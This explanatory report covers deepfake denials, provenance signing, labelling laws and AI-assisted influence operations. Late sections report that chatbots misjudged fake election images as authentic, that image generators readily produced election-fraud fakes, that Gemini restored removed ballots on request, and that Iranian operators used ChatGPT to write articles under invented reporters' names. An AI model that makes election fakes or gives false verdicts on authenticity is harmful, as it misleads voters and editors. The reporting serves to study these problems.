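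In July 2023, during Sudan's civil war, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol posted that footage of himself and another politician was AI-generated, arguing that samples of their voices were easy to find. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) classes the footage as a perceived rather than confirmed deepfake, and reports that 35.2% of the public's reactions rejected the AI explanation. One person who rejected it pointed out that the recording had three speakers whose voices sometimes overlapped, which AI could not yet easily produce. This argument was reasonable in 2023, but it depended entirely on forgery being difficult, so it becomes weaker as the tools improve.

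Some denials are too vague to check. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that after riots in France in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of spreading AI-generated images of the unrest but did not say which images he meant. Images of real violence and fabricated ones were both circulating, so he may well have been right about some of them. But a politician who names no particular image can cast doubt on all of them, and authenticating one does not disprove the claim. A vague denial therefore carries less risk of being exposed as false than a specific one.

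Accusers can also make true evidence easier to deny. Walker (2026) explains in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that the monologue in Ken Paxton's advertisement reworked things James Talarico had really said, sometimes without their context. Sarah Kreps, who ran the experiment with emails to legislators, told Walker that Paxton would probably have done better to let the quotations stand on their own. Talarico would have had to defend the remarks if the footage had been genuine, but he could truthfully answer the AI version by saying it was fake.

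A denial can also help without convincing anyone. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers a military commander on trial before the International Criminal Court who claims that somebody cloned the voice on a recording of an unlawful order. The claim may delay the case and force the prosecution into an expensive dispute between experts. If a politician makes the same claim four days before an election, the uncertainty only has to last until the vote.

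### Would they have denied it anyway?

Politicians denied real evidence before they could blame AI. In 2017 Jim Fouts, an American mayor, dismissed tapes of himself insulting women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them. The same year Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photos. Cavedon-Taylor points out that false claims of a rigged American election in 2020 led to a deadly riot without the help of deepfakes. People who believed those claims rejected an official result even though no forgery had cast doubt on it.

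The best experimental evidence for this sceptical view comes from Schiff and colleagues' third study, in which 2,996 people read about a scandal and then saw a claim of misinformation, a plain denial or an apology. The claim of misinformation raised support for the politician by 0.10 standard deviations more than the apology did, but by only 0.06 more than the plain denial, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the dividend may therefore come from simply denying the scandal. The researchers note that plain denials may also work better now because people are used to hearing about fakes, in which case the comparison would hide part of the dividend.

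The evidence gives less support to the sceptics' claim that denials work through partisanship. A denial that blamed political opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's own party and by 0.17 among members of the other party. Strong partisans may not need an excuse to keep supporting a politician, but many other people seem willing to accept one. The effect on real voters could be smaller, because participants saw the scandal and the denial within minutes of each other and the politicians were no longer in office. In one of the experiments, a fact-check that rejected the denial removed the politician's gain, although that gain was small.

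### How to tell whether the dividend has grown

Nate Persily of Stanford told Walker that bad actors who dismiss real material as fake are a bigger worry than people who fall for fakes. That may be right, but showing that cheaper fabrication is the reason requires a comparison over time.

The most direct test would be to repeat Schiff and colleagues' experiment every year or two with the same recordings and the same denials. Text would serve as a comparison, because false written reports have always been cheap to produce. If denials of video became more effective and denials of text did not, cheaper video fabrication would be the most likely cause. If both became more effective by the same amount, a general rise in distrust or partisanship would be a better explanation. Between 2021 and 2022, the effect of blaming opponents rose for both text and video, so the existing results cannot distinguish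 between these explanations.

Researchers could also show a random half of participants how easily anyone can fake a clip like the one they are about to see. Ternovski and colleagues found that a warning alone makes people doubt genuine videos, so researchers would need to test whether a denial adds more doubt among participants who saw the demonstration than among those who did not. Some participants should see a plain denial and others no response, to separate the effect of blaming AI from that of denying and from the harm an apology does to the politician.

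Experiments would still not measure the change that the Bayesian example predicts first, that more guilty politicians deny. Researchers would have to collect expert-authenticated recordings of misconduct from each year and count how many of the politicians in them called the recording fake, apologised or said nothing. A list of notorious denials cannot provide the denial rate, because it leaves out everyone who admitted that the recording was real.

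## Can sources make themselves believable again?

A politician can plausibly call a genuine recording fake only if the recording alone no longer convinces people. The publisher then has to add something that is hard for a liar to copy, such as a reputation that exposure would ruin or a signature that nobody else can produce. Governments can also make fabrication riskier by punishing it.

### A reputation to lose

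An outlet that expects to publish for years loses future readers if they catch it faking, so the risk of exposure can deter faking when the expense of fabrication no longer does. America's independent newspapers had a great deal to lose by 1920, and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* kept more of its subscribers after showing them how hard fakes are to spot. But readers often cannot tell whether a report was accurate. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro modelled this problem in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006).

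In their model, some outlets always learn the truth and report it. The others are right only most of the time and can report whatever they like. Readers do not know which kind they are reading, so they judge an outlet by its reports, and a report that fits what they already believe makes the outlet seem more likely to be the first kind.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all outlets are always right and the other half have evidence that points to the right answer 90% of the time. Readers think there is a 20% chance that a minister took a bribe. A less reliable outlet finds evidence of the bribe, which makes guilt 69% likely. If it reports that the minister is guilty, readers lower their estimate that it is a good outlet from 50% to 43%. If it clears the minister, they raise the estimate to 52%. Readers who were already 80% sure of the minister's guilt would instead raise their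 estimate after an accusation and lower it if the outlet cleared the minister.

An outlet gains more from honesty when the truth comes out, because readers then know that an outlet that got it wrong is not one of the good ones. In this example, the outlet does best by reporting what it found if readers eventually learn the truth at least 30% of the time. Gentzkow and Shapiro also found that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce bias.

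Reputation therefore protects readers best on questions that get settled. Election totals come out within days, but the public may never learn who ordered the police to fire on a crowd. A fake that confirms what readers believe can even improve an outlet's reputation until someone convinces them it was fabricated. Cheap fabrication could make convincing them harder, since loyal readers can dismiss the evidence against their outlet as another fake.

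### How a camera signs a photograph

A witness whom nobody has heard of has no reputation to risk, but may own a camera that attaches a provenance record. Most such records follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. They work roughly like this:

1. The camera computes a hash of the picture, which is a short string of characters that changes if even one bit of the file changes.
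2. It writes a manifest that contains the hash and says which device took the picture and when.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate shows whose key it is.
4. Editing software that supports the standard adds a signed entry describing each change, with a new hash.
5. The viewer's software recomputes the hash, compares it with the one in the manifest, and checks the signature and certificate.

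Forging a manifest without the key is computationally infeasible, according to *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026). That makes a signed manifest an excellent signal in Spence's sense.

Removing the manifest is easy, though, and WhatsApp does it by default. Even innocent changes, such as cropping or compressing a video before posting it, break the match with the hash, as *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media* (2024) points out. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) examines a remedy that adds a watermark (a hidden pattern in the picture) and a fingerprint (a looser kind of hash that tolerates small changes). Software can use either one to find the original manifest in a database, but it can confirm that the file is an exact copy only if the hashes also match.

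*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) stresses that valid credentials show how a file was made, but not whether the event in it happened. An honest manifest would have shown that Eugène Appert's 1871 composites were not single photographs, but his pictures of hired actors would have passed every check. The camera can also fail. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture it had not taken.

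In 2023, Leica began selling a camera that signs its pictures, and in 2025 Google built signing into its Pixel 10 phones. Some editing tools and platforms also support the signing standard. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a book from October 2026, still rates coverage as low.

### When a missing signature looks suspicious

If signing becomes normal, people will start to wonder why a recording has no signature. The same book calculates how much they should wonder. Let x be the share of recordings that are fake and v the share of genuine ones that carry a provenance record. A detector catches a share s of the fakes and wrongly flags a share f of the genuine recordings. If an unsigned recording passes the detector, the chance that it is genuine is

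(1 − x)(1 − v)(1 − f) / [(1 − x)(1 − v)(1 − f) + x(1 − s)]

The table uses the book's assumptions that 30% of recordings are fake and that the detector wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. This report adds the column without a detector.

| Genuine recordings that are signed | No detector | Detector catches 70% of fakes | Detector catches 90% of fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 88% | 96% |
| Half | 54% | 79% | 92% |
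| Nine in ten | 19% | 42% | 69% |

The book's arithmetic is correct, but its only figure for widespread signing, 69%, assumes the better detector. The book also says that detectors get worse with each new generation of AI models, so 42% may be more realistic. Someone who has no detector should believe fewer than one in five of these recordings.

This suspicion is reasonable. When proof is easy to provide and check, an audience learns something from a sender's failure to provide it. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) summarises this older result from economics.

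Widespread signing can be worth the harm it does to unsigned footage. Suppose people without a detector see 100 recordings, 70 genuine and 30 fake, and believe any that are at least as likely to be genuine as fake. With no signatures, they believe all 100. If nine in ten genuine recordings are signed, they believe those 63 and reject the other 37, so they avoid every fake and lose only seven genuine recordings. If only half are signed, unsigned recordings are still slightly more likely to be genuine than fake. People go on believing everything, including all 30 fakes, until more than about 57% of genuine recordings are signed.

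The calculation holds the number of fakes fixed, although forgers would make fewer if nobody believed unsigned footage. It also treats all genuine unsigned recordings alike, even though some would come from people with old phones and others from protesters who deleted the signed record because it showed where they were standing. Mahmud and colleagues note that a lack of proof is ambiguous when proof is sometimes unavailable. Viewers should therefore be more suspicious of an unsigned clip from a broadcaster, which could easily have signed it, than of one from a bystander. Ferrara similarly suggests starting with official announcements, election information and news with a large audience.

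### Fines and labels

The fake Biden call in New Hampshire cost a dollar to record and led to a $6 million fine. If such a call were worth $100,000 to the person behind it, a fine that large would deter them as long as they saw at least a 1.7% chance of paying it. A foreign operator using a false name has much less reason to fear a fine.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the federal, Indian and European rules below.

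| Place | Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The existing law on automated calls covers cloned voices | February 2024 |
| More than 30 American states | Political ads that use AI usually need a label | Varies |
| India | Platforms must label synthetic content and embed permanent markers in it, and must act on government or court orders within three hours | February 2026 |
| California | AI companies must attach provenance data to the images they generate and offer a free detection tool | August 2026 |
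| European Union | Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose it, with an exception for obvious art and satire | August 2026 |

Labels on fakes have the opposite effect from signatures on genuine footage. If 30 of 100 recordings are fake and the makers of 20 fakes label them, only 10 fakes remain among the 80 unlabelled recordings, and the chance that an unlabelled recording is genuine rises from 70% to 88%. This benefits honest witnesses, but also those who broke the law by not labelling their fakes. The more people obey a labelling rule, the more there is to gain from breaking it, so enforcement matters most when compliance is high.

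Compliance does not look high so far. More than 70% of the AI ads that researchers found in the 2026 midterms had no AI disclaimer, although the law did not require one in every case. It is too early to judge the European rule, which gave the makers of AI systems already on the market until December 2026 to start marking their output.

Penalties also push deceivers towards methods that are harder to punish. Mahmud and colleagues designed a game that penalises a sender if a reliable check contradicts a claim, and they point out that this makes omission more attractive than outright lying. During India's 2024 election campaign, one of the most damaging clips was a minister's real speech, cut to reverse its meaning. Making the clip had not required AI, and police made arrests.

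### Labels that chatbots don't read

Someone who doubts a picture may now ask a chatbot about it. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested how well this works. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that, in text, six chatbots consistently refused to endorse false claims about elections but made some factual errors in their rebuttals.

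They did much worse with pictures, audio and video. Every AI tool in the study produced convincing fakes, including a government memo claiming that millions of voters were ineligible and a picture of an invented raid on people registering voters. When the researchers asked chatbots whether these fakes were authentic, most answered wrongly, even about images they had generated themselves. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, also found that several models gave false answers about fake content, sometimes after the organisation had published a correction.

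The Brennan Center repeated the test after California's law took effect, and the chatbots still failed. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most of them did not check for the digital labels the law requires. This should be fairly easy to fix, because reading a label in a file is much simpler than judging whether a picture looks real. In the forging example, evidence kept most of its value when readers could check it easily. A chatbot that read labels would make checking labelled files very easy, though it would also have to recognise genuine footage as genuine.

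Unaided people do not do much better. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that American adults identified about 71% of images from early versions of the generator Midjourney, but only 54% of those from models released since 2025.

Some safeguards got weaker during the year. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, reran the image tests on six generators in October and found that only OpenAI had made real safety improvements. ChatGPT now responded to requests for election-fraud images with cartoons. Google's Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images. In an earlier test, a tool from the video company Runway had replaced mail ballots with ordinary letters in a scene of ballot tampering, but Gemini put the ballots back when the researchers asked.

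### Borrowing somebody else's name

A deceiver with no reputation can try to use a publisher's. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes an Iranian network that invented seven reporters and offered their work to small and medium-sized outlets around the world. The network got almost 100 articles published, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Most were about the war between the United States and Iran.

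The operators typed their instructions in Persian, and ChatGPT revised the articles and wrote the covering letters to editors. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) adds that most of the reporters' biographies placed them in the United States and that the operators gave them social media accounts. The Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the reporters. Other articles appeared in a section of the American site Daily Kos where anyone can post without an editor's review.

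The technique is old. In 1983 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, planted an anonymous letter in an Indian newspaper, the *Patriot*. The letter, supposedly from an American scientist, claimed that the United States had created AIDS. Both the KGB and the Iranian network hid a message that suited a government behind a supposedly independent American. OpenAI thought the Iranian network looked like a commercial firm working for a client, but could not identify the firm.

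Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI not only saved the Iranians time but also gave them prose that "looked and felt and read authentic". A similar operation would have found such prose much harder to produce a few years ago. Fluent English no longer helps an editor tell a professional journalist from an impostor.

But good prose was not enough. In August 2024 OpenAI had banned another Iranian operation, which used ChatGPT to write long articles and published them on five fake news sites of its own. OpenAI found no sign that anyone was sharing them on social media. The later network used outlets that already had readers. In its 2026 investigation, OpenAI also found that campaigns aimed at established outlets seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. This favours the view that distribution is the main obstacle,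 although AI apparently helped the later network overcome it.

The Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed at the same time borrowed credibility with much less help from AI. Its operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one event took place, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded by proposing an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. A signed video of the event would have passed every check, because the event was real and the deception was about who had asked for it. The campaign also ran a fake research centre whose local employees, Antoniuk reports, apparently did genuine research without knowing that they worked for Russians.

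Operators who invent reporters lose little when they are exposed, because they can create a replacement in minutes. The outlet that published the invented reporter is embarrassed, which gives its editors a reason to check new contributors more carefully. They could ask for references from other editors, proof of identity or a meeting in person. But a real journalist in Tehran who writes under a false name to stay out of prison might fail all of these checks.
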